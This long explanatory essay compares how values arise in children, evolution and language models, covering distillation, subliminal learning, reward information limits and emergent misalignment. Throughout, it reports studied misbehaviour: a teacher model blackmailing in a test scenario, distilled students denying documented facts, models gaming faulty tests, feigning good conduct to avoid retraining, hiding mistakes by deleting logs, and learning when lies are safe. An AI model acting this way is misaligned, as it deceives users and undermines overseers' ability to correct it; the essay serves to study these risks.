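Pope wrote his essay before long reasoning became a standard part of AI training. A commenter asked whether such reasoning brings back the arrangement he called specific to evolution, in which a great deal of inner activity takes place for each outer update. Another commenter pointed to two differences from evolution. Training can adjust the weights according to the contents of the reasoning, which evolution can't do with an animal's experiences, and the network doesn't start again from nothing after each problem.

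### A child and a language model

Children and language models both learn from what earlier people said, but models learn from far more of it. A common estimate is that a child hears around 100 million words in her first ten years. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reads more than 100,000 times as many. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* warns against taking such ratios too literally, because a token's effect depends on the model's design and training, and because training on a small dataset repeats the same text many times, unlike anything a child experiences. The kind of language also matters. Adults speak to a two-year-old in short sentences about things in the room.

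Culture also has a bottleneck, because a child hears only a limited sample and only what she can work out from it survives. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) taught people invented names for about half of 27 pictures and then asked them to name them all. Each person's answers became the next person's lessons. After ten steps, the names were much easier to learn. In a version where the researchers removed duplicate names, parts of the words came to stand for a picture's colour or movement.

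Too little time to memorize can have a similar effect. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* studies networks that see all the examples but stop training early. The regular part of the language needs far fewer examples than the irregular part to survive from one learner to the next.

If moral rules behave like these languages, the rules that last will tend to be those a child can learn from a few examples. Human values could then be simple partly because many generations of children had to learn them, whatever the size of the genome. This pressure applies only weakly to a model, because it is trained on enough text to learn the exceptions as well as the rules.

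A child also meets her culture gradually, and with innate drives already at work. She has been hungry, hurt and comforted for years before she can read a word about justice. Like Ana and Ben, she learns from frowns, so a rule matters somewhat to her before she can state it. A model has no equivalent of these drives and early experiences during pretraining. It is trained on a sermon and a parody of the sermon in no particular order, and learning to predict either one lowers its error. It can learn in detail that some people condemn an act and others approve of it, without anything in this process giving it either attitude. What values a model acquires from text beyond this, and what later rewards add, are separate questions.

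The people who teach a child values have a stake in how she turns out. Parents live with her, share her genes and may depend on her in old age, and neighbours will have to deal with her as an adult. Their interests don't fully match hers, and a family or church may teach obedience because it suits them. But they watch what she does and correct her when she behaves badly. Most of the people whose writing trains a model wrote for other human readers and will never know what the model learned from them. Its developers do have a stake, but they are more like a school than a family, because they teach many pupils at once and have commercial reasons to care how those pupils turn out.

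### From one model to the next

Developers often use distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on text that an older model (the teacher) wrote. As in human culture, the student can learn more than anyone meant to pass on.

Arthur Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, used a Qwen model from China as a teacher. An automated grader rated about 44% of the teacher's answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre as lies. Conmy collected the teacher's responses to 20,000 general prompts, removed the few that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and trained a small Llama model on the rest. The share of documented facts that the Llama model denied rose from about 1% before training to about 35% afterwards.

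Adding 660 prompts about China with Qwen's answers raised the figure to 48%, while adding the same prompts with an honest model's answers lowered it to around 5%. So the honest answers protected the student, which leaving the subject out had not done.

Other traits pass on less reliably. Conmy's teacher, a Gemma model, blackmailed almost every time in a test scenario that gave it the opportunity. One student trained on its answers blackmailed in at most 1% of trials, while another's rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts from the second student's training data made no difference, but replacing the teacher's answers to those prompts with a better-behaved model's cut the rate to 8.7%.

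Teacher and student came from different model families in these tests, so the meaning or style of the text probably carried the trait. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) supports this for similar data sets, which had passed biases between families even after filtering. Simple methods that turn words and sentences into lists of numbers could identify the topic of the hidden bias. Much of culture may spread similarly, through people's tone and choice of examples.

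Models can also transmit preferences through data that has no meaning. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training. In their experiments with numbers, the transfer worked only if both models started from the same base model or very similar ones.

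*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometrical reason. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where θ₀ is the shared starting point, Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is how far the teacher moved. If training on the numbers shifts the student by δ, the squared distance between the two changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

If there are two weights, with Δ = (0.6, 0.8), ε = 1 and δ = (0.1, 0), the data moves only one of the student's weights, but the squared distance to the teacher falls from 1 to 0.89. Any small step that points partly in the teacher's direction brings the student closer to the teacher as a whole, including its preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a single vector in the model's internal activity, which has roughly the same influence as the teacher's instruction.

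Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning was fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small adapter, and it was strongest for adapters of medium size. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when training and testing used the same prompt, but in 13% when the test had no prompt, which was close to the 9% for a model without this training.

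*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this to the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same step size for adapters of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each adapter size, the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

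Feng and colleagues suggest that when a student model has little room to change, or too many lists to memorize, adopting the preference that shaped the lists is simpler than storing them one by one. This resembles Zador's argument that a small genome favours general rules. Feng and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from very simple preferences, and they suspect that a complicated trait would need a larger adapter.

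The copy can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found strong transfer between similar ones. Sometimes the student's preference for a related colour rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a love of owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model and learned only from numbers its predecessor produced, much as each child starts with a new brain and learns from the previous generation. The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the standing instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction.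 The results come from three chains, two of them chosen because the first teacher produced plenty of usable data, so the rate of decay may not be typical.

Majorities and punishment can keep a human custom from fading, but these chains have no equivalent of either. Culture also has no parallel to the dependence on a shared starting point. No two people begin with the same synapses, so a daughter can't pick up her father's fondness for owls from lists of numbers he wrote.

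Developers can introduce something like conformity without intending to. Suppose that 60% of the texts on some question approve and 40% disapprove. A model that predicts perfectly will give each answer in that proportion, like a child who copies adults at random. But developers often use a setting called temperature to make the likelier answers likelier still. At a temperature of 0.5, the model approves with probability

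0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%.

If a second model learns from those answers and a third learns from the second model's answers, with the same setting each time, approval reaches 83% and then 96%. The conformist children took eight generations to reach 91%. Real training data mix many sources and ways of expressing an opinion, which would slow this down, but a minority view could still disappear over successive models without anyone arguing against it.

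## What pretraining data and rewards each specify

A model that can predict both a sermon and its parody has learned what preachers and parodists care about, but this does not determine what the model itself will aim at. Developers try to set its aims later, largely through rewards. Rewards carry far less information than text, so what a model can learn from them depends heavily on what it already knows.

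### Predicting many kinds of people

During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss for that token is log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with a 1-in-8 chance has a loss of 3 bits. Knowing what a writer wants often lowers the loss. A letter that opens with a complaint about a rent increase will probably mention wages or damp walls, while a landlords' newsletter on the same subject is more likely to mention mortgage rates. The network learns what tenants and landlords each want and how each argues.

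The pretraining loss doesn't favour a tenant's opinions over a landlord's. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It* that nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, and they think a network likewise doesn't have to be friendly to predict what friendly people will say. Their argument shows that a network could imitate friendly people without having friendly aims, but not that it will have some other aims instead. A model has to continue a text as somebody, and it has mostly read about humans. A prompt in a tenant's voice usually gets a tenant's opinions. Later training makes one character the default, normally a helpful assistant, but most of what the model knows about how such a character would behave comes from pretraining.

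### One reward, several motives

In RL, the model writes an answer and a program or a person scores it. In the simplest method, training then moves the weights in the direction

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ),

where R is the score, π(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the t-th token of its answer, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises it fastest. The same R multiplies every token. If an answer comes out right despite a mistaken step halfway through, training makes the mistaken step more likely along with everything else.

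Developers often sample several answers to the same problem and subtract the average score from each one's score. If two of four answers are right, the right ones count as +0.5 and the wrong ones as −0.5. If all four are right, they all count as 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. The scores rank the answers but contain no explanation of why one was better than another.

Suppose a model has to repair a program that sorts invoices by date. It gets a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes ten tests, and 0 otherwise. Three versions of the model have different motives.

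| Situation | Wants working software | Wants to pass the tests | Wants its overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests are correct | Repairs the program, earns 1 | Repairs the program, earns 1 | Repairs the program, earns 1 |
| One test is wrong, and the overseer does not know | Repairs the program and reports the test, earns 0 | Writes code that satisfies the wrong test, earns 1 | Probably does the same, earns 1 |
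| There are no tests, and nobody will look | Repairs the program | Has no reason to bother | Has no reason to bother |

If training contains only the first situation, the rewards cannot tell these versions apart. An observer who wanted to infer the motive from the rewards would calculate

odds afterwards = odds before × P(rewards | motive A) / P(rewards | motive B).

When both motives lead to the same answers, the fraction stays at 1, even after a million episodes. Gradient descent does not calculate odds, but both motives earn the same reward, so reward does not push the model toward either one. Which motive it ends up with then depends on which it was closer to when RL began, and perhaps on simplicity bias.

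Scoring errors make this worse. If one task in 100 has a wrong test, the version whose goal is working software averages 0.99 while the one whose goal is passing the tests averages 1, so training favours the second.

Developers can add situations in which the motives lead to different behaviour, for example by breaking some tests on purpose and rewarding the model for reporting them. This works only for differences someone has thought of. It also fails against a model that behaves well only to avoid being retrained, because that model would report the broken tests too.

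### Measuring what a network learned from text

The loss during pretraining gives a rough measure of how much the network learned. This method is called prequential coding, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a way of sending a message.

A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender transmits a text one token at a time, using the network's current predictions to choose the code, so a token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. After each token, both of them train their networks on it, which keeps the networks identical. By the end, the receiver has the text and also the trained network. Sending the same text with the finished network would have taken fewer bits, and the difference is an estimate of the network's description length:

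Σᵢ [log₂(1/pᵢ) − log₂(1/qᵢ)].

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gave to token i just before training on it, and qᵢ is the probability the finished network gives it. On a graph, the sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is about zero for random text, because the loss never falls, and small for very repetitive text, because the loss falls almost at once.

In a made-up example of where most of the bits come from, a network trains on a trillion tokens and finishes with a loss of 3.0 bits per token.

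| Part of training | Average loss (bits per token) | Excess over 3.0 | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 billion tokens | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3 billion |
| Next 99 billion | 3.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 billion |
| Last 900 billion | 3.1 | 0.1 | 90 billion |

The total is 142.5 billion bits, or about 18 GB, 24 times the capacity of one copy of the human genome. Most of it comes from the long final stretch of training, when the loss is hardly falling. This network learns an average of 0.14 bits per token.

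The number of weights does not appear in the calculation. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) states that the information in the data determines the information in the model. The method also helps measure simplicity in a network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) counts a model as simple if the network learns it quickly, whether or not people would find it simple.

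Finzi and colleagues warn that the estimate is heuristic, because it subtracts one upper limit from another and the result need not be an upper limit on anything. It was typically several times larger than the estimate from a slower, more rigorous method, although the two methods mostly ranked the data sets in the same order by how much they contained to learn. In all the data they tested, only a tiny fraction of the information was learnable structure. Web text had the most, ahead of records of chess games, while over 99% of the information in a set of small images was unpredictable detail.

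Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes a cruder check based on storage capacity. It assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, and arrives at 3 bits of capacity per token, which implies 30 bits per parameter. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that small models could store in the experiments on random text, the capacity would be 0.36 bits per token.

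A large total doesn't show what the network learned. The 18 GB in the example could include a great deal about human values or hardly anything. It surely includes a lot if the model was trained on what people write, but nobody has measured how much. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which applied the loss-curve estimate to artificial training data, found that the estimate could separate broad sources of data but was less good at ranking similar data sets by usefulness.

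### At most one bit per episode

A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit. It carries less when the result is easy to guess. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Total for a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 125 KB |
| 10% | 0.47 | 59 KB |
| 1% | 0.081 | 10 KB |
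| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1.4 KB |

A million episodes can therefore provide at most 125 KB of information about the rule for giving rewards, however complicated that rule is. The Dwarkesh Podcast points out that an episode may also run to tens of thousands of tokens before its single reward arrives. It adds that for most of training, each sample in RL carries far less information than one in supervised learning, where the network imitates example answers. At 10,000 tokens per episode, a reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, over a thousand times less than the 0.14 bits in the pretraining example.

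The limit applies only to the reward. Developers also choose the problems, which contain information of their own. If the model uses tools or searches the web during an episode, it receives further text that can affect what it does next.

A model can also develop a great deal of skill without new information from outside, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Kolmogorov complexity counts almost none of this skill as information. Finzi and colleagues argue that it is the wrong measure for an observer with limited computing power, because the strategies such a program discovers are new to that observer. So the 125 KB limits how much the model can learn about the reward rule, but does not necessarily limit how much skill it can develop by following the rule.

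More detailed feedback carries more information. A mark on a ten-point scale can carry up to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Ranking four answers from best to worst can carry up to log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits, and separate right-or-wrong verdicts on the 20 steps of a proof can carry up to 20 bits. If a stronger model gives its probabilities for every token, the feedback can run to thousands of bits per answer.

### How little has to change

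If rewards carry so few bits, a very small adapter should be able to store whatever they teach. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested this on competition mathematics problems. The model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 KB. The smallest standard adapter for that model, with rank 1, had 3 million parameters, and training only the adapter worked as well as training all of the model's weights.

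With supervised learning, by contrast, small adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, at a point that depended on their size. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the adapters running out of capacity. By the lab's count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RL, trained on 5.3 million episodes (10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 attempts per question). At one bit per episode, the rewards total 666 KB, less than a thousandth of the genome's capacity and less than a tenth of Yudkowsky's 7.5 MB for brain wiring.

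Much smaller adapters also work. The researcher who led the memorization experiments on random text also led a study of these, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their adapter changes a table of weights W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W itself, and the P tables are random and never change, so training adjusts only the numbers v. All the tables in the network can share these numbers, and *How Low Can You Go* (2026) uses this sharing to train adapters with as few as one parameter.

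Training 13 of these numbers, or 208 bits, with RL raised a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised learning the model has to store every detail of the examples, relevant or not. In RL, features that help earn reward keep appearing in the successful answers, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

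The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three rounds, so it received up to 90,000 bits of reward and stored 208. Either most of the rewards were redundant, or the adapter had no room for the other information they carried. The size of the gain also depends on the testing conditions. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different test setup, training 13 parameters raised the same Qwen model's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%. Its average on six tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, rose more, from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights could change.

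Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, which supports a version of this explanation because Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. All the tests were mathematical, so we can't assume that 26 bytes could change what a model values.

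In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to conditional description length. They define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to that model's weights. The shortest program cannot be computed, so they searched for short ones using compressed prompts, compressed training examples and small adapters. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised a model with 32 billion parameters to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without help, none of the models they tested scored above 29.6%.

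The method has the usual problem with language choice, because it does not count the code in standard software libraries. Higher scores could also require very large programs. A smaller model needed a program of about 6 GB to reach its best score on the same problems. For models that had already been through the developers' later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, because the weights already contained what the longer programs would otherwise have supplied.

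Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used short updates to prove how well a model would do on new problems. For m training problems and an update of C bits, a simplified form of their result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average score on new problems of the same kind falls short of the training score by no more than about

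√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

With 10,000 problems and δ = 5%, a 208-bit update loses at most 9 percentage points. For a 20,000-bit update, the limit is 83 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

To get short updates, Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter with RL, then used its token-by-token predictions to train a tiny one. Training a tiny adapter directly often gives poor results because rewards are sparse, according to Bridgewater's (2026) summary of the work. The final updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the first ones and kept 84–97% of the performance. This guarantee covers a model's scores but not its motives. A model whose goal is working software and one whose goal is passing tests can both have short updates and perfect scores.

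### Comparing the reward channel with the genome

Rewards are the closest match in ordinary training to the genome's size limit. Both put a small amount of information about what to favour into a system that contains far more. Byrnes guesses that the brain's reward circuitry takes thousands of lines, about 250 KB, which is of the same order as the 666 KB for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

But the genome has to encode the brain's reward circuits, while the rule that scores a language model is outside the model. That rule may be a set of tests, a person's judgement or another network with billions of weights. It can be any length, because the one-bit limit applies only to how much information about the rule the model gets from each episode. Developers can also raise the total by running more episodes. A billion episodes would carry up to 125 MB, whereas a child's genome does not get longer with age.

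The stream of smiles and frowns that a child receives is a better match for the model's rewards. One yes-or-no signal per waking minute adds up to 6.3 million bits by age 18, close to the 5.3 million episodes of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That closeness is a coincidence that depends on assuming one signal per minute, but both streams provide a learning system with verdicts on its behaviour. A reward rule produces those verdicts, and it came through the genome for the child and from engineers for the model.

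A million bits is also not a tight limit on which goal a model acquires. In Carlsmith's example, 50 bits were enough to pick out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts. Fifty episodes could supply those bits if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. In practice, most episodes rule out almost nothing, because a model that wants to be useful would get the same verdict as one that wants to look useful. The number of bits matters less than whether any of the episodes distinguish between the goals in question.

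### A goal as a pointer

These small updates work because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Goals may also take only a small update, because K(G | W), the description length of a goal given a world model, can be small even when K(G), its length without one, is large. "Be honest with the person you are talking to" takes about a hundred bits to send to someone who speaks English, but applying it requires distinguishing a lie from a joke, a mistake, a line in a play and a tactful silence.

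A short pointer to a concept can easily pick out the wrong one. "Honest" and "honest in the eyes of the person scoring" take nearly the same number of bits to specify, and both concepts appear in what people write. If a network already has the concept of honesty, a longer description of it would not necessarily help, but examples in which the scorer is wrong would help.

If training changes behaviour mainly by redirecting a model towards something it already represents, then training on a narrow subject should sometimes change behaviour on many others.

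### Bad code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues found such a case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was the same. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of character who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

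*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises the follow-up work. Other researchers produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice and on examples of cheating on a reward, and some found internal features resembling personas that contribute to it. Soligo and colleagues reported that misbehaving everywhere is an easier solution for a model than misbehaving only on the subject of the training data. Harmless data can have a similar effect. In a later study by Betley and colleagues, training on outdated bird names led models to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century.

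The pointer account explains these results well. The model learned about careless advisers and Victorian naturalists in pretraining, and selecting one of them can require a smaller change to the model than learning a special rule for code or birds. The bird names contain almost no information about nineteenth-century opinions on other subjects, so the opinions must have come from pretraining.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead argues that models behave badly because narrow fine-tuning erodes their earlier safety training. That could explain why a model stops refusing harmful requests. But *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* notes that the effect also appears in "helpful-only" models, which developers trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Erosion of safety training can hardly be the full explanation there, and it does not explain the bird names either.

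Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 prompts from real conversations were to the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, prompts closer to that data drew answers that scored as more evil. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Rewriting bad advice as code, or bad code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

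A switch to a different character everywhere would not fade with distance like this. For comparison, Li and colleagues told four models to be evil and found an average correlation of only −0.08, but the individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In the model with −0.66, the instructions produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning had. For three of the four training sets, open-ended prompts, which give a model more room to say something evil, were also closer to the training data. The fourth, insecure code, did not have this problem and still showed the pattern, so distance probably matters. But the comparison with models told to be evil is weaker evidence for this than the averages suggest.

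*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. A few good examples appeared to realign misaligned models almost at once when the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, realignment was slower, and they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

Overall, emergent misalignment supports a modest version of the pointer account. Narrow training can bring out behaviour that pretraining supplied, even on subjects far from the training examples. But the pointer does not seem to select one complete character for all situations. It depends on the subject and format of the examples, and sometimes on details as trivial as their length.

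### One direction for goodness

Researchers can often describe the change with a single direction inside the network. They record the internal activity as a list of numbers while the model gives misaligned answers, do the same for aligned answers to the same questions, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average(misaligned) − average(aligned).

Removing v from the model's activity can make it behave better. In one set of tests, Soligo and colleagues found that directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice were very similar. Their cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Some writers on AI safety conclude that a model's morality lies in a very small space, and that human values must be simple enough to fit there.

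But a short pointer can refer to a complicated concept, as in the elephant example. If a network's internal activity at some layer consists of 5,000 numbers, a direction in that layer takes 80,000 bits, or 10 KB, at 16-bit precision, and is useless without the rest of the network. A model with 8 billion weights at one byte each shows that a usable grasp of good and bad can fit into 8 GB, along with everything else the model has learned. But 8 GB is more than ten times the genome's capacity, and nobody knows what share of the model's 8 GB concerns values.

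There may not be a single direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. In their tests, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the one from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that a direction found by subtracting averages may also capture differences in content or style, so two models could have similar directions partly because both were giving advice.

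A single scale would also leave out most of what people disagree about. Two people can both rate honesty and kindness as good and still differ over whether to tell a dying man that his son is in prison. One number per action could record each person's verdict, but predicting their verdicts in new cases requires knowing how each weighs honesty against kindness. A more informative test would measure how many directions are needed to predict moral judgements about such conflicts, and how much of the network is needed to compute them.

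### Values in written documents

Developers now use written documents, as well as examples and scores, to specify what they want. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and priorities the company hopes Claude will have and gives reasons for most of them. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar purpose, and sets out whose instructions take priority when those from OpenAI, a business customer and a user conflict.

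Such documents can convey much more than a pass-or-fail score. A text of 25,000 words has roughly 150,000 characters. If a language model can predict English at about one bit per character, the text carries about 150,000 bits, the most that 150,000 pass-or-fail episodes could carry. A document can also give the reason for a judgement. For example, a developer can write that a model should report a faulty test because the user needs working software, whereas a score of 1 for reporting it leaves that reason out.

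Adding the document to the pretraining data would teach the model to predict it, along with the other statements of principle in the data. Developers would still have to train the model on examples or rewards to make it act on the document. If another model grades the answers against the document, that grader interprets words such as "honest" using concepts it learned in pretraining. If the grader gives full marks to any answer that sounds honest, the model in training can get full marks without being honest, however carefully the developers worded the document.

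## Whether the missing limit makes an AI's values easier or harder to shape

A grader that can't tell honest answers from ones that only sound honest rewards both. Similarly, early humans gained from looking trustworthy whether or not they were. Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's small size pushed evolution towards real honesty in at least some people, and that network training has no equivalent pressure. Other writers agree that training has no such limit, but expect this to give developers more control over an AI's values than evolution had over ours.

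### Honesty as the cheaper solution

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that our ancestors had to look honest to keep their friends and allies. A person can do this by being honest, or by lying only when a lie is safe and worthwhile. Lying selectively takes a great deal of knowledge, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a handful of genes could not encode a complete guide to it. Our ancestors also had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to judge when they could get away with lying. Genes that made people care about honesty solved the problem with far fewer instructions. Gradient descent has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it can find many other ways to make a system look honest.

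They don't claim that evolution reliably produces kind animals. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs so they can have more of their own. They also expect gradient descent to give different results from selection on genes even in an identical environment, so they don't think developers could solve the problem by raising AIs in simulated tribes.

Sympathy may have started as a similar shortcut. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans predicted each other by using their own brains as a template. Their brains didn't fully separate imagining a feeling from having it, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. A neural network starts without a humanlike brain, so it has to learn how people work from the outside, and learning to predict pain this way gives it no obvious reason to mind the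 pain.

The honesty argument combines two explanations, the size of the genome and the limited intelligence of our ancestors. A small calculation shows how far the second one goes by itself. Suppose that a successful lie brings a benefit of 1 and that exposure costs 20 in lost trust. If the chance of exposure is q, the average gain from a lie is

(1 − q) − 20q.

Now suppose half of all opportunities to lie carry a 1% risk of exposure and the other half a 20% risk. A lie in the safer situations gains 0.79 on average, and one in the riskier situations loses 3.2. Someone who lies whenever a situation looks safe, and who judges a share a of situations correctly, gains an average per opportunity of

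½ × [0.79a − 3.2(1 − a)].

A person does better by lying selectively than by never lying if their judgement (a) is above about 80%, and worse if it is below. The calculation does not include genome size.

The genome also never needed to hold a guide to when to lie. A mind that can predict consequences needs only one rule, which is to lie when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. The rest is knowledge about what other people notice and remember, and humans learn that from experience. Children lie clumsily at first and get better at it. So the genome's limit can't by itself explain why people didn't become calculating liars. On this reading, a drive for honesty helped our ancestors because, when it evolved, they were poor judges of when a lie was safe.

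This correction gives Yudkowsky and Soares a better argument than the one about storage. Our ancestors became honest before they could judge well which lies would succeed, but a language model may learn these in the opposite order. Throughout pretraining it learns from stories and court reports about fraud, alibis and confidence tricks, and developers reward it for honesty only later. By then it may already judge well which lies would succeed. If so, it would lack the limitation that made plain honesty the better policy for our ancestors, whatever the size of the network.

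Simplicity bias might still favour honesty, since "be honest" is shorter than "be honest unless lying helps". But if a network already has the concepts, the exception adds very little length. Under the penalty model of simplicity bias, a 50-bit exception only has to save 50 bits of error over an entire training run to be worth keeping. Lying also requires keeping track of who believes what. The computation this takes may discourage lying more than the extra length does, though a model that reasons through many steps has computation to spare.

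Another reason for optimism is that the network already has a concept of honesty, so later training only has to attach a motive to it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the network also has a concept of seeming honest, and that a scorer who misses a lie would reward the network for seeming honest.

### Training as selective breeding

An AI's values may be easier to shape because gradient descent changes the weights directly. It can adjust a weight by any small amount, while selection can only choose between variants of a gene. RL also gets feedback after every episode, rather than once per generation as evolution does. Sex randomly combines genes from two parents, but developers can add up the corrections from thousands of episodes and apply them to a single model.

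Developers can also revise what they have trained into a model. Suppose a company finds that its coding agents sometimes delete a log file to hide a mistake. It can write several thousand situations in which an agent has made a mistake, reward the agents that report it, and test the result within days. Someone trying to breed a similar fault out of an animal would have to wait for helpful genetic variants to appear and spread over many generations. Those variants would act through the layout of the brain, so they might also make the animal timid or slow to learn.

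Sceptics reply that repeating a crude process quickly does not make it precise. If the scorers reward agents that appear to have reported everything, more episodes only make the agents better at appearing to. The best answer is that speed matters because people learn between rounds. If developers notice problems while they are still small, and can fix them as fast as they appear, they can keep up with the problems in a way that evolution could not. But this answer does not apply to problems that developers miss.

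Developers can also have other AIs search for situations in which a model misbehaves, then train the model on those situations. Our ancestors had no close equivalent, since no predator tried to trick them into having fewer children. They did encounter ideas that spread by persuasion instead of by birth, such as religious vocations that forbid children, but this did not give people a robust desire to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, training a model against some deliberate attacks may leave it unprepared for other kinds.

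Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI training is less like natural selection than like selective breeding. Breeders choose both an animal's surroundings and which animals reproduce, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. Over thousands of years, breeders turned wolves into dogs, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Dogs count as a success because they mostly behave as their owners wanted, even though they do not try to maximise their number of descendants. On this view, training should do better still, because a network can contain a concept of what its developers want, which no dog genome can.

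The comparison with breeding also reveals some problems. Breeders select animals for good behaviour without seeing the reasons behind it, and a dog that leaves the roast alone while its owner is in the kitchen may eat it when she leaves. Breeders have also never had to manage a dog that understood the breeding programme, as an AI might understand its training. And they sometimes want the wrong thing, as developers do when they reward answers that users enjoy and get a model that flatters people. In that case, the training worked, but the developers chose the wrong thing to reward.

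Pope makes a more basic objection to the evolutionary comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares treat contraception as a sign that a trained system can pursue something other than what it was selected for once conditions change. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope answers that each modern person started with a fresh brain and learned their values in modern surroundings, rather than learning them on the savannah and then moving to the city. In his view, the ancestral and modern environments are therefore two separate training runs, and a difference between their results does not show how one trained system behaves in a new situation.

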